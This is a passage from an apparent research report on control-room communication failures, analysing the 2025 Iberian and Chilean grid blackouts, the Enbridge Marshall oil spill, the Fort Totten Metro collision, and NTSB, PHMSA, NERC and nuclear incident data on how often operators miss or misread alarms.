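Red Eléctrica, which operates the Spanish grid, and the country's large power companies have blamed each other. Red Eléctrica said that conventional plants had not absorbed as much reactive power as required and that some generators had disconnected too soon. The companies said that Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few plants that could control the voltage. The panel's findings partly support both sides. Some conventional plants did not meet the requirements, though the panel said a few might have been exempt. The manual reactors and the high voltage limit were the responsibility of Red Eléctrica and its regulator, and Enlit reports that the panel addressed its recommendations mainly to grid operators.

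In a joint statement published by Strategic Energy, industry associations also defended renewable energy companies by pointing out that Spanish rules at the time did not allow renewable plants to take part in voltage control. Spain changed the rule on 12 June 2025, six weeks after the blackout. The old rule strengthens the case for treating the blackout mainly as a shortage of voltage control, since even a fully informed control room could not have ordered the plants to provide it.

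The panel was asked to find technical causes, not to assign liability. Its members included an expert from Red Eléctrica, but also regulators and grid operators from a dozen other countries, so the panel is a better guide to the causes than either party to the dispute.

### Chile, 25 February 2025

Two months before the Iberian blackout, Chile lost its entire national grid because a protection system disconnected a healthy line. The Coordinador Eléctrico Nacional, which oversees the grid's operation, reconstructed the sequence in *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025).

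The line runs between the substations of Nueva Maitencillo and Nueva Pan de Azúcar. Its two 500-kilovolt circuits were carrying about 1,800 megawatts, roughly a sixth of the country's demand. Its owner, Interchile, protected each circuit with two independent sets of relays. The relays use a communication channel to compare the current entering one end of the circuit with the current leaving the other. If the two differ, current must be escaping somewhere in between, and the relays open the breakers.

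The communication module of the first set had failed, so its comparison function was inactive. The second set was still protecting the line over a backup channel. At 15:15:41 the first set was resynchronising during an attempt to recover its channel when it opened breakers on both circuits, although there was no fault on the line. Having two sets makes it less likely that a real fault will go undetected, but more likely that the line will be disconnected by mistake.

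The power shifted to the parallel 220-kilovolt lines, which began to oscillate and disconnected within about a second, splitting the grid in two. The south had too little generation and collapsed in about five seconds. The north had too much and lasted about four minutes before high voltages disconnected its plants and customers one after another.

Interchile, which owned the relays, described their action as "unexpected and unforeseen" and could not explain it when the coordinator published its study three weeks later. The national control room may have known even less. Among its corrective measures, the coordinator reminded every company to request a work permit before any intervention on the grid, citing the origin of this failure. A permit request would have let the coordinator reduce the flow on the line first, or move the work to a time of low demand. With less power on the line, the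 parallel lines might have coped with its loss.

### The loss of Transelec's control system

The blackout also cut the supply to the main control centre of Transelec, a large transmission company. Transelec (2025) wrote to the coordinator that its batteries could not keep the SCADA system running and that a control fault stopped the backup generator from starting automatically. Staff started the generator by hand at 15:20. They also tried to switch to a backup control centre, but the SCADA software there would not restart, and they had to telephone its manufacturer in the United States. Transelec's SCADA returned at 17:39, almost two and a half hours after the blackout began.

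Everyone at Transelec could tell at once that the system was down, and staff began working on the problem within four minutes. At FirstEnergy, where the loss was silent, operators took almost an hour and a half to tell their computer staff that something was wrong with their screens. Transelec's hidden weakness was in its backup power, where no one had acted on any sign of a fault before the company needed it.

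To restore a dead grid, operators first open breakers to divide the network into sections. A power plant that can start without outside electricity then energises one section at a time, because a small plant will trip if it has to supply too much load at once. The operators therefore have to know which breakers are open.

The coordinator believes that losing Transelec's SCADA slowed this work. Until 17:39, the coordinator had no live information on whether Transelec had finished dividing its network in the southern region of Araucanía, except for three breakers at one substation. Another company, Transchile, reported delays on two of its lines as a result and did not finish its own switching there until 18:21.

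Transelec denied that the loss had delayed the restoration:

- Its staff had mobile and satellite telephones and were in contact with the coordinator throughout, although the direct telephone lines did not work fully until 17:55.
- It had staff at substations around the country, and they operated equipment on site and connected several power plants before SCADA returned.
- The country did not recover its full supply until several hours after SCADA was back, so other problems must have caused the delay.

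The last argument is weak because it shows only that other things also went wrong, and a late start to one step can delay every step after it. The second argument has some support, since staff clearly could work without SCADA. But the coordinator's records count against it in Araucanía, where Transelec finished switching at 19:02. If crews had already opened all the necessary breakers by hand, these would have appeared open as soon as SCADA returned at 17:39, so some of the work was evidently still to do at that point.

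Yet much of the delay in the south had nothing to do with Transelec's SCADA. The Pilmaiquén power plant tripped four times between 15:52 and 16:13 because another company, STS, connected a line before its neighbour had finished dividing the network. Generators at the Canutillar plant tripped at 17:20 and again at 18:14, both times after someone closed the same breaker, which the restoration plan did not include. The plant later waited 32 minutes for Transelec to open a breaker, although Transelec's SCADA had been back for more than half an hour.

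SCADA also failed outside Transelec. The Ralco power station's substation sent no SCADA signals during the restoration, and Velar's conference presentation *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025* lists several failed SCADA systems, as well as power plants that could not synchronise with the grid. Velar agreed with the coordinator that Transelec's loss of SCADA delayed the recovery. Velar reports that 90 percent of household and other regulated demand was back within nine hours. None of these accounts includes an estimate of how much sooner that would have happened if Transelec's SCADA had worked.

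The coordinator also commissioned an audit of Transelec's SCADA and telecommunications from Quanta Technology, a US consultancy, and has released a public version, according to Global Transmission. *Apagón 25F*, coverage by the Chilean newspaper La Tercera, reports Quanta's finding that the required tests would have revealed the potential weakness in the control building's power supply. Quanta also criticised a "vague and deficient understanding of the problems". These findings are strong evidence that Transelec could have prevented the loss of its SCADA, but they do not establish how long the loss delayed the restoration.

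The coordinator was not neutral in the investigation. The Chilean news outlet Mediabanco quoted a critic who objected that the coordinator was "judge and party". In August 2025 the national electricity regulator charged the coordinator and eight companies. TVR's *Corte de luz* reports that the regulator later fined two other companies, CGE Transmisión and Engie, for failing to maintain the backup installations of their SCADA systems. Those fines suggest that poorly maintained backups were a wider problem in Chile than the dispute over Transelec implies.

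## What investigations of pipeline and railway accidents found

The operators of an oil pipeline through Marshall, Michigan, had a correct warning on their screens, unlike the grid operators in South Australia, Spain and Chile. A leak alarm appeared five minutes after the pipe burst on 25 July 2010, but they explained it away for 17 hours and restarted the pumps twice. A year earlier, the Washington Metro's automatic train control stopped detecting a stationary train and sent another into it. Controllers there were also receiving about 8,000 alarms a week about faulty track equipment.

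### Seventeen hours at Enbridge

Line 6B carried crude oil 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario. Its owner, Enbridge, ran it from a control centre in Edmonton, Alberta. The main account of its rupture is the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012). Its investigators' factual report, *Control Room and Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA)* (2012), describes the calls and alarms in more detail.

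The company had planned to stop the line for ten hours. In the last minute of the shutdown procedure, old cracks in a corroded stretch of pipe just beyond the Marshall pumping station opened into a split more than six feet long.

| Time | What happened | How the control centre explained it |
|---|---|---|
| 5:58 p.m. | The pipe ruptures. Pressure at Marshall falls to zero, and the station shuts itself down | Effects of the planned shutdown |
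| 6:03 p.m. | The leak-detection program gives its most severe alarm, which clears within minutes | A vapour gap in the line |
| 4:04–5:03 a.m. | First restart. Leak alarms return, and pressure beyond Marshall stays at 3 psi or less | The line had drained and needed filling |
| 7:20–7:52 a.m. | Second restart. More leak alarms, and pressure stays at 4 psi or less | Too little pumping power |
| 10:16 a.m. | A shift lead asks a regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line | The manager doubts there is a rupture |
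| 11:17 a.m. | A gas company worker telephones to report oil in a creek | Staff begin closing valves within a minute |

The line spilled an estimated 843,444 gallons, 81 percent of it from the two restarts. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and the clean-up had cost more than $767 million by 2012.

### How the leak calculation works

Enbridge's leak-detection program compared the oil entering a section of pipe with the oil leaving it. The two can differ without a leak, because a section holds slightly more oil at high pressure than at low pressure. The program therefore combined a hydraulic model of the line with live readings of flow, pressure, temperature and density to calculate what the meters should show. In simplified form, it looked for

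imbalance = oil in − oil out − change in the oil stored in the section.

An alarm appeared when the imbalance passed about 50 cubic metres in 5 minutes, 100 in 20 minutes or 300 in 2 hours. These thresholds correspond to leaks of 600, 300 and 150 cubic metres an hour, so the program could detect a large rupture quickly but took longer to detect a smaller leak. During the first restart the pumps were sending about 1,500 cubic metres an hour into the line. If all of it had escaped, the loss would have passed the first threshold in two minutes.

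The model assumed that the pipe was full of liquid. If the pressure falls below the oil's vapour pressure, some of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a gap in the liquid, which pipeline engineers call column separation. Oil pumped into the line then fills the gap, so little comes out at the far end and the pressure hardly rises. A large leak produces the same meter readings.

A rupture also causes column separation, because the pipe empties and the pressure collapses. The analysts who saw signs of vapour in Line 6B were therefore probably right that it was there, but they thought it explained the alarm when it was a consequence of the rupture.

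A gap can hold only so much oil, though, and a hole has no such limit. Given enough pumping, the two look different:

| Evidence | Gap without a leak | Rupture | What staff saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil in compared with oil out | They match once the gap is full | They never match | About 1,600 m³ in and 270 m³ out on the first restart |
| Pressure beyond Marshall | Rises once the gap is full | Stays low | Never above 4 psi |
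| Location | Usually high ground | Anywhere | Nearly flat country |

Staff had pumped 1,600 cubic metres of oil into the line, and only 270 had arrived. They calculated that about 632 cubic metres had drained from the line during the shutdown and would need to be replaced, which left about 700 unaccounted for. At 6:35 a.m. a shift lead went through these figures with the on-call supervisor and said that they had either packed the oil into the line somewhere or "put it on the ground". Packing that much extra liquid into a full pipe would have raised the pressure. The leak-detection analyst thought the pumps had not pushed hard enough, and the supervisor told them to try again.

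The amounts pumped and received differed by more than 80 percent. Enbridge already had a rule that staff should treat a leak as confirmed if the difference exceeded 10 percent, or if the shortfall came without a rise in pressure.

### Why staff believed in the gap

Staff had attributed three earlier leak alarms on Line 6B, in October 2009, April 2010 and June 2010, to column separation. The company had no record of any such alarms before July 2009, when it lowered the line's pressure because of corrosion. Staff therefore had a precedent for this explanation, and the lower pressure was a reason to expect more column separation. But all three separations were beyond the Stockbridge terminal, more than 40 miles further along the line than Marshall. The shift lead still told the supervisor that they quite often had column separation at Marshall.

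Three alarms in a year seem too few to create such a strong belief, so experience with Enbridge's other lines probably mattered more. One analyst told investigators that three of the five calls in a typical shift concerned column separation, and several operators said most leak alarms came from column separation or faulty instruments. Few of those involved had experienced a real rupture. They practised on a simulator once a year, but it did not reproduce the leak program's alarms.

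Most alarms for rare events are false, so staff could reasonably doubt a single leak alarm, but this one came with other evidence. The pressure at Marshall had dropped suddenly and the station had shut itself down, and the company's procedures listed both as signs of a leak. Staff had to alert field crews immediately if they had three signs together, and they had three by 6:03 p.m.

Several features of the program and the procedures made the alarm easier to dismiss:

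- The alarm cleared when the flow stopped, because the program then had no flow to compare. Staff knew that shutdowns cleared leak alarms, but the procedures did not mention it.
- The program could not calculate reliably with vapour in the line, so the analysts' instructions were to report that it was unreliable and leave the decision to the operator. The control room's procedures expected a verdict of "valid" or "false", and the analyst chose "false". An unreliable alarm is weak evidence of a leak, but it is no evidence that the pipe is sound.
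- One station's valves were closed for an inspection, and the program was still using pressures from behind them. This added false signs of column separation until the analyst corrected the settings, at about the end of the first restart.

The analyst on duty during the restarts had 20 years' experience as an operator, while the operator running the line had three and a half. The NTSB concluded that the analyst had become the team's leader in practice, though the analyst's job was only to judge whether the program was working. The operator told a colleague that the line had drained "or else I'm leaking. One of the two." The operator at the Sarnia terminal also suspected a leak and said later that the analyst had dismissed the idea.

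The first shift's alarms might have revealed the rupture, but the second shift reviewed the records only from 4 a.m., according to one of its shift leads. The operator who took over later that morning thought the explanation made no sense, went back to the previous evening's records and found the sudden fall in pressure. Because he was using the same records, this is the best evidence that the others could have recognised the rupture. Enbridge staff also identified the leak in a later simulation, but that is weaker evidence because they knew where it was.

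The regional manager doubted that there was a rupture, saying "We haven't had any phone calls," but residents had been calling the emergency number about a strong smell since 9:25 the previous evening. Firefighters searched for natural gas, found none and left, and nobody told Enbridge. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators had similarly taken the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. The factual report records that a shift lead asked an electrician at the pumping station whether he had seen anything, so the NTSB was slightly too harsh in finding no evidence that control centre staff had sought information from anyone near Marshall. The electrician had checked the station and found no oil, but the rupture was 0.6 miles away.

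### The ten-minute limit

The same control centre had made this mistake in March 1991, when another of the company's lines ruptured at Grand Rapids, Minnesota. Staff in Edmonton attributed the readings to column separation and instrument error and kept pumping for more than an hour. The line spilled 1.7 million gallons, about twice as much as at Marshall.

The company then adopted a rule requiring operators to shut down and isolate the line if they saw abnormal pressure or flow "for which a reason cannot be established within a 10-minute period". The wording left a gap because column separation counted as a reason. A later procedure closed part of this gap by requiring a shutdown if staff could not restore the column within ten minutes. They could then restart only if a field crew had found no leak and a supervisor agreed.

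During the first restart, staff used a draft procedure the company had circulated for comment in May 2010. It covered starting a line with a known gap. Staff could estimate how long filling would take and start counting the ten minutes only after that time had passed. They had used the procedure once before, on a line they had deliberately drained into tanks. At Marshall nobody had established that the gap was harmless, and the shift lead made the estimate with the pumps already running. For the second restart, the verdict of "false" let them follow the procedure for a temporary alarm, which permitted normal operation.

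One operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the ten-minute limit, while managers were confident that the limit would keep any leak from becoming very large. If staff had followed it, pumping would have added at most about 66,000 gallons at the flow the pumps later reached, compared with the 683,436 gallons that the two restarts supplied.

### Fort Totten, 22 June 2009

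At about 4:58 p.m. a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train. This account follows the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010).

The Metro divides its track into blocks and uses an electrical circuit to detect a train in each. A transmitter at one end sends a coded signal through the rails to a receiver at the other. If the block is empty, the signal arrives and energises a relay, and the system treats the block as vacant. If a train is there, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal, the relay drops, and the system treats the block as occupied. A broken wire would also stop the signal, making an empty block look occupied, so trains would stop unnecessarily but safely.

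The track circuit at Fort Totten failed by showing an occupied block as empty. Along with the coded signal, the transmitter's output transistors were producing unwanted pulses, known as parasitic oscillation, which passed through the metal equipment racks to the receiver without reaching the rails. The pulses kept time with the coded signal, so the receiver could not distinguish them from it, and the relay stayed energised with a train standing in the block.

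Five days earlier, a crew had replaced the device that feeds the signal into the rails with another manufacturer's model. To make the circuit work, they raised the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 percent, which made the pulses strong enough to energise the relay. From then on, the circuit missed almost every train.

The fault caused no collision at first because the trains kept moving. The system sends speed commands only to blocks it detects as occupied, and a train brakes if it receives none. Trains entering the faulty block lost their commands, coasted into the next block and got them back. IEEE Spectrum's *US Safety Board Determines DC Metro Crash Was Failure* quotes the NTSB's finding that train operators did not report these losses because brief ones were common.

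On 22 June the line was congested, and one train entered the block at about 25 miles an hour instead of the permitted 45. It stopped inside the block, and the control system no longer detected it. The train behind had also stopped, but 39 seconds later it received a command to proceed at 55 miles an hour. A curve and a fence hid the train ahead, and when the operator applied the emergency brake, there was not enough distance left to stop.

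### Eight thousand alarms a week

The software in the Metro's control centre could detect some faulty circuits by comparing neighbouring blocks. Each week it issued about 5,000 alarms for blocks that appeared occupied without a train and about 3,000 for blocks that appeared vacant when they should have been occupied, an average of one alarm every 76 seconds. About 100 of the system's 3,000 circuits produced most of the alarms, usually by switching repeatedly between occupied and vacant.

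The Metro classed both kinds of alarm as minor, although a false "vacant" reading can cause a collision and a false "occupied" reading only delays a train. Its software deleted any minor alarm that nobody acknowledged within 60 seconds. The symbol for a faulty block also returned to normal whenever the circuit seemed to recover. The circuit at Fort Totten had been giving false "occupied" readings on and off since December 2007, so when it began to miss trains, the new alarms came from a circuit already known as a nuisance.

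The software also removed a train from the screen, without any alarm, if all trace of it vanished for 30 seconds. Designers had added this feature to clear "ghost" trains that flickering circuits created, and it deleted more than 1,000 of them a week. A real train might therefore also disappear from the screen without warning.

The NTSB concluded that controllers could not have been expected to know about the impending collision. This seems right for the last minute, since the screens were not designed for preventing collisions. The alarms had been appearing for five days, however, and that was long enough to take the block out of service. The controllers had little chance of picking them out, but maintenance staff had better information:

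1. The crew that changed the device noticed the circuit flickering and reported it. The maintenance desk opened a work order on 17 June, and nobody had acted on it by the day of the collision.
2. The crew watched two trains pass and believed that the circuit had detected them. Recorded data show that it missed the first.
3. The crew leader said that tests at three points along the block had all succeeded. The recorded data could not confirm this, and the same test failed in the middle of the block after the accident.

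The crew's supervisor told investigators that he would take a faulty circuit out of service, but added, "The mentality now is move trains."

The Metro had also had a similar failure in June 2005, when a track circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect two stopped trains in succession. The operators of the trains behind stopped about 50 and 20 feet short. Engineers identified the circuit from computer records the same evening. They then required technicians to test the middle of a block as well as the end, and wrote a program that searched past data for circuits that had failed to detect a train. Four years later, none of the technicians investigators interviewed knew of the new test. The NTSB judged that using it would have revealed the fault in the 2009 accident.

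It is less certain that the search program would have helped. Its developers recommended running it once a month, and the Metro had no records of whether anyone did. The fault lasted five days, so a monthly check had roughly a one-in-six chance of falling within that period, and a weekly check had about a five-in-seven chance.

### What the operators could have known

Enbridge's staff could have recognised the rupture from information they already had. The first shift had three listed signs of a leak within five minutes, and by 5 a.m. the second shift had figures that a gap in the oil column could not explain. The Metro's controllers had no comparable evidence, and their screens removed much of what they did have. Telling controllers to take alarms seriously would have been useful in Edmonton but almost meaningless in Washington, where they would have had to investigate 8,000 alarms a week.

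Both cases involve alarm overload, in different forms. At Enbridge, staff had few enough alarms to examine one by one and did so, but past false alarms had led them to the wrong explanation. On the Washington Metro, the obstacle was the number of alarms. The moving train's console also showed a false status, displaying 55 miles an hour as a safe speed.

The Metro accident counts as a human-machine communication failure because the train operator relied on a false speed command and the control centre's alarms were unusable. Marshall is a less clear case. The leak alarm reached the right people in time, and in its statement of probable cause the NTSB blamed their training, not the display. But the alarm could not distinguish a gap from a rupture, and it vanished while oil was still escaping, so the alarm system was partly responsible. Two accidents are too few to show which form of failure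 is more common. The 13 pipeline accidents that the NTSB compared in its 2005 study are better evidence.

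## What incident records say about how often this happens

Five years before the Marshall spill, the NTSB had noticed that some liquid pipelines kept leaking after their SCADA screens showed signs of a leak. Its 2005 study covered the 13 liquid-pipeline accidents it had investigated between April 1992 and October 2004. The NTSB found that some aspect of the SCADA system had made ten of them worse.

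That high proportion can't be generalized to all leaks, because the NTSB investigates only a small number and tends to choose severe ones. Other records, which include far more events, suggest a lower proportion.

### Ten of 13 pipeline accidents

The NTSB defined a SCADA factor broadly, counting controllers' training and whether they acted appropriately as well as alarms, display formats and screen accuracy. The ten accidents could therefore include one in which a badly trained controller received a clear, correct alarm, so the number of human-machine communication failures may be lower than ten. The main problem was the delay between a controller recognising a leak and acting on it.

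The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2005), a letter to the pipeline regulator, describes what happened in several of these accidents:

- At Gramercy, Louisiana, in 1996, an alarm showed that more liquid was entering the line than leaving it. It appeared 11 seconds after one alarm and 4 seconds before another, and the controller misread it. An hour later the same alarm appeared on its own, and he understood it.
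- At Winchester, Kentucky, in 2000, the first leak alarm came two hours before the controllers shut the line down.
- At Kingman, Kansas, the controller saw an alarm for rapidly changing pressure and waited for the pressure to return to normal, as it had in the past.
- At Chalk Point, Maryland, in 2000, the SCADA system could not monitor the line while it was being cleaned, so the controllers had no alarm to misread.

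The Gramercy accident involved alarm overload. Chalk Point involved poor observability, since the system had no information to provide. The NTSB also noted problems with the selection, training or qualification of controllers in six of the ten accidents.

A survey answered by 87 percent of the targeted control centres shows how common some of these conditions were on pipelines in general. Of 78 centres, 26 had no plan for reviewing their alarms. More than a quarter of the companies did not rank alarms by importance, and only 23 of 91 centres had a simulator on which controllers could practise for a leak. Such conditions make controllers more likely to miss an alarm, but the survey did not measure how often they did.

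### Who notices a pipeline leak first

US pipeline companies have to report spills to the federal regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), on a form with a field for who or what first identified the release. Shaw, Phillips, Baker and colleagues (2012) analysed the reports from January 2010 to early July 2012 in their *Leak Detection Study* for PHMSA. They concentrated on 197 liquid releases along the right-of-way, the strip of land a pipeline crosses between company sites. They separately examined 28 releases from the pipe itself that were larger than the average of 29,230 gallons.

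| First to identify the release | All 197 releases | 28 larger releases |
|---|---|---|
| Control room (a controller or the software) | 33 (17%) | 13 (46%) |
| Field staff, patrols and contractors | 52 (26%) | 7 (25%) |
| The public and emergency responders | 59 (30%) | 8 (29%) |
| Whoever had damaged the pipe | 11 (6%) | 0 |
| Pressure tests and other means | 10 (5%) | 0 |
| No answer on the form | 32 (16%) | 0 |

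Excluding blank forms, the control room was the first to detect the release in one case out of five. The share was lower for gas pipelines. The control room was first for 22 of 141 releases from long-distance gas lines and 1 of 276 from local distribution networks, where customers and firefighters usually smell the gas.

The study's summary gives a more favourable figure: SCADA identified 43 of the 152 liquid releases where it was working. But the form recorded only whether SCADA information had assisted in detecting the release, so the 43 could include releases that a passer-by had already reported by telephone.

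Most of the leaks that the control room missed were probably too small for its instruments to detect. Leak-detection software can't distinguish a small loss from ordinary errors in the flow meters, and half of the releases from the pipe itself were about 1,000 gallons or less. The control room was the first to detect only 20 of the 169 releases that remain after excluding the 28 larger ones.

The larger releases are a better test because a large rupture should be visible on the screens. SCADA was working in all 28 cases, yet someone outside the control room noticed 15 of them first. Companies reported that SCADA had helped to detect 19 of the 28, so in at least six cases it provided useful information but someone outside the control room noticed the release first. These six are the best candidates for human-machine communication failures, though in some of them a telephone call may have come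 just a minute before a controller would have acted. Shaw and colleagues also thought that in several of the larger releases, company procedures might have allowed controllers to ignore alarms or restart pumps.

The forms can't settle such cases because they don't record when the control room became aware of the release. The delay that the NTSB had identified as the main problem starts at that moment.

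A researcher working only from the incident forms would classify the Marshall spill as a failure of technology and miss that people had disbelieved a correct alarm. The Marshall form records that SCADA did not detect the spill, that the leak-detection software was not functional, and that staff took zero minutes to reach the site. These entries may be defensible, since the analysts had judged the software unreliable, and the form counts arrival time from when the company identified the spill, 17 hours after the rupture.

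Incident counts also depend on how well companies look for leaks. *Rethinking PHMSA Incident Data Through Detection Pathways*, which analyzes 1,976 gas pipeline incidents from 2010 to 2024, points out that an event enters the database only if someone detects it and it exceeds a reporting threshold. A company with better detection may therefore report more incidents and look less safe. According to the article, comparisons between companies can reverse after accounting for how each one finds its incidents.

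### Lost monitoring tools on the grid

NERC's records begin with the loss of a tool, whether or not anything bad followed. Grid companies report the loss of an EMS function, such as SCADA or the state estimator, if it lasts at least 30 minutes and significantly affects their ability to make operating decisions. An early analysis covered 521 events between October 2013 and April 2019, or about 93 a year. NERC's later analysis covered 220 events from 2018 to 2020:

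| Function lost | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| State estimator or contingency analysis | 103 | 47% |
| SCADA | 77 | 35% |
| Remote terminal units | 25 | 11% |
| Data links between control centres | 13 | 6% |
| Automatic generation control | 2 | 1% |

None of the 220 events led to the loss of a generator, a transmission line or any customer's supply. The median duration was about an hour in each of the three years.

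NERC had assigned root causes to 203 of the events. The largest group, 67 events, came from management and organisation, a category that includes poor planning of work and poor handling of changes. The records also include 16 events that followed a loss of power supply, and four complete losses that began when badly configured networks flooded themselves with traffic. In 2020, when many staff worked from home or in split shifts during the pandemic, some companies responded slowly because they had no adequate plans for working that way.

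The number of reports fell by a third between 2018 and 2020, but much of that fall probably reflects a change in the rules. From April 2019, a revised standard made clear that companies in the United States and several Canadian provinces had to report only a complete loss of monitoring or control. They could still report partial losses voluntarily. The details fit this explanation:

| Reported events | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
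|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88 | 74 | 58 |
| Transmission companies: state estimator or contingency analysis | 40 | 28 | 10 |
| Transmission companies: SCADA | 22 | 21 | 27 |
| US reliability coordinators, all functions | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Canadian reliability coordinators, all functions | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Reports of partial losses fell sharply, while reports of SCADA losses did not. Among reliability coordinators, reports fell in the United States but rose in Canada, where the new standard had not taken effect in several provinces, though the numbers of coordinators are small. NERC also attributes the fall to support staff whom many companies now have on site around the clock, and who fix some problems before they reach the 30-minute threshold. Both explanations are probably true, but the reports alone can't show how much each contributed.

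The new standard also might not require a company to report the sort of failure that preceded the 2003 blackout. FirstEnergy lost its alarms, but its SCADA system kept collecting readings for most of the afternoon, so the fault would probably not count as a complete loss of monitoring.

The 220 harmless events are too few to show that losing these tools is safe. If each loss had a 1 percent chance of contributing to a power cut, 220 losses in a row would still contribute to none about one time in nine. The real chance could therefore be as high as 1 percent, or far lower.

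A rough calculation suggests why harm is rare. The 341 registered transmission owners and operators reported 178 events in three years, or about one per company every six years. If an event lasts about an hour, each company is without the tool for roughly one hour in 50,000. Serious trouble on the grid is also rare, so it would seldom coincide with the loss of the tool by chance. The calculation understates the risk, because some events go unreported and the mean duration may be longer than the median.

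It also assumes that the two are independent, which isn't always true. In Chile in 2025, the blackout itself cut power to Transelec's SCADA, and storms can damage lines and communication equipment together.

The loss of a tool isn't necessarily a communication failure. Operators who know that the state estimator has stopped can work around it, but the loss is more dangerous when they don't know. NERC sorts the events by function, duration, type of company and cause, but not by whether the operators knew, so its figures don't show how many losses they were unaware of.

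### The cost of nuclear incidents

Nuclear plants report incidents too, but attempts to connect those incidents to control room technology are less direct. Corrado's (2017) doctoral dissertation, *Technological Advances, Human Performance, and the Operation of Nuclear Facilities*, reviewed incidents in the United States from 1955 to 2010 that reached at least level 3, or "serious incident", on the International Nuclear Events Scale. It tested the hypothesis that technical changes to operators' work make incidents caused by human error more expensive, by comparing the cost of incidents at facilities that had recently made such changes with the cost at facilities that hadn't. Incidents cost more on average at the facilities that had made changes, and a t-test found that the difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would be unlikely to produce a difference that large.

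This is weak evidence of how often communication fails. The sample contains only facilities that had a serious incident, so it can't show whether new technology makes incidents more or less common. A technical change to operators' work doesn't mean that operators lacked information. The cost of an incident also depends on the size of the plant and the price of replacement power, and one very expensive accident can dominate an average, although Corrado also examined the costs with outliers removed. Companies don't choose plants for new equipment at random, and may begin with those that already have problems. The scale dates from 1990, so earlier incidents were rated in retrospect.

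In a follow-up study, Corrado looked at 12 nuclear facilities from 2008 to 2013. Those that spent more on upgrades had higher capacity and reported more incidents, though these were minor. New equipment may have confused operators and caused more small errors. The increase could also have come from better instruments detecting more small faults, or from the installation work itself, which creates more chances for something to go wrong. With 12 facilities, it would be hard to tell these explanations apart.

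### What accident files leave out

When an operator doubts a breaker indication, sends a crew to check and learns that the indication was wrong, the operator has recovered from a human-machine communication failure. People outside the company hear about it only if the company chooses to share it. Accident files therefore contain the cases in which people failed to recover, which makes false indications look both rarer and more dangerous than they are.

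Investigators also work with hindsight. An alarm that seems impossible to miss afterwards may have looked just like the thousands of false ones before it. At Gramercy, investigators knew which alarm mattered, but the controller had to pick it out from the 150 to 200 leak alarms that, according to the NTSB, the system gave each day. That was more than 50,000 a year, until the company later reduced them to 60 a day. The controller said he always saw certain leak alarms when he adjusted that section of the line.

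Some evidence never reaches investigators. On 10 June 1999 a petrol pipeline ruptured at Bellingham, Washington, and two boys and a young man died as a result. The controller and his supervisor declined to speak to the NTSB because of a criminal investigation, so the agency could not establish in detail what the controller had done or whether it was appropriate.

Bellingham also shows why a factor that contributed to an accident isn't necessarily its cause. As pressure built about ten minutes before the rupture, the controller tried to start another pump, but the SCADA system did not carry out the command. A colleague had been adding records to the live system's database, and the system stopped responding. Then a valve further along the line closed without a command, and the pressure behind it rose from 215 to 1,494 pounds per square inch in about a minute. Once the system was working again,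 the controller restarted the pipeline and shut it down only after a leak alert and a report of a petrol smell, according to the NTSB's *Overview of SCADA Related Pipeline Accidents*.

The NTSB's *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington, June 10, 1999* (2002) lists five factors in its statement of probable cause:

1. a construction company had damaged the pipe in 1994, and the pipeline's owner had not inspected that work adequately;
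2. the owner misjudged the results of later inspections and did not dig up the damaged section;
3. it did not test all the safety devices at a new terminal under realistic conditions;
4. it did not find out why the valve kept closing;
5. it allowed database work on a SCADA system that was running the pipeline.

Only the fifth concerns communication between the operators and the equipment. A sound pipe might have withstood the pressure, and a working SCADA system might have let the controller prevent it. But a count of accidents to which SCADA contributed would include Bellingham as one accident, just as if the SCADA fault had been the only cause.

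### What a proper rate would need

The NTSB's ten out of 13 is the share of investigated accidents that had SCADA trouble. To learn how dangerous the trouble is, one would also need to know how common it is among all leaks, including those that ended well. Call that share *q*. Of *N* leaks, *qN* had SCADA trouble, and ten of those were among the accidents the NTSB investigated. The other (1 − *q*)*N* leaks produced three. A leak with SCADA trouble was therefore

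(10 / 3) × (1 − *q*) / *q*

times as likely as any other leak to become one of the 13. The answer depends heavily on *q*:

| Share of all leaks with SCADA trouble (*q*) | How many times likelier such a leak was to be among the 13 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30 |
| 50% | 3.3 |
| 77% | 1 |

Such trouble would look extremely dangerous if it occurred in 10 percent of all leaks, but if it occurred in 77 percent, the NTSB's result would be what chance would produce. Nobody has measured this share, *q*. The survey results and the number of alarms at Gramercy suggest that it was well above zero, which would make the true ratio smaller than it first appears from the ten accidents.

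Even a reliable ratio would mix two effects. SCADA trouble can make a spill larger, and the NTSB may also be more likely to investigate a spill if the control room missed it.

A better study would start from occasions when operators needed information, rather than from accidents. Control room computers already log alarms and commands, so a pipeline company could take every sudden pressure drop over several years and record how long the controller took to respond. Reviewers who didn't know how each event ended could judge whether the screens had shown the controller the necessary information. Counting operating hours would let the company calculate the rate of communication failures, and comparing events with and without such failures would show how much the failures mattered.

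A study of whether poor information makes abnormal events more likely to end badly would have to be large. Suppose that 1 percent of events end badly when the information is good and 3 percent when it is not. Researchers would need roughly 760 events with good information and 760 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. No single company is likely to have that many. Severe accidents alone are too few. The National Academies' *Ensuring Timely Pipeline Shutdowns in Emergencies* (2024) found that some types of pipeline incident have grave consequences but happen too seldom to show up as trends in the reports.

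Grid companies are closer to having the right data, because NERC already collects reports of tool failures that did no harm. NERC would also need to know what was happening on the grid during each failure and when the operators found out. But it expects the 2019 rule change to reduce reports of partial losses, which include the silent failures of alarms and state estimators that are hardest to notice from the control room.

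## Simulator experiments and observation of operators at work

Unlike accident investigators, researchers with a simulator can give several crews the same fault, change one feature of the control room and compare how the crews cope. Much of the experimental work tests Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves people less able to take over. Experiments with students mostly support it, while experiments with licensed nuclear operators mostly don't, and the researchers disagree about why.

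### Students and the lumberjack effect

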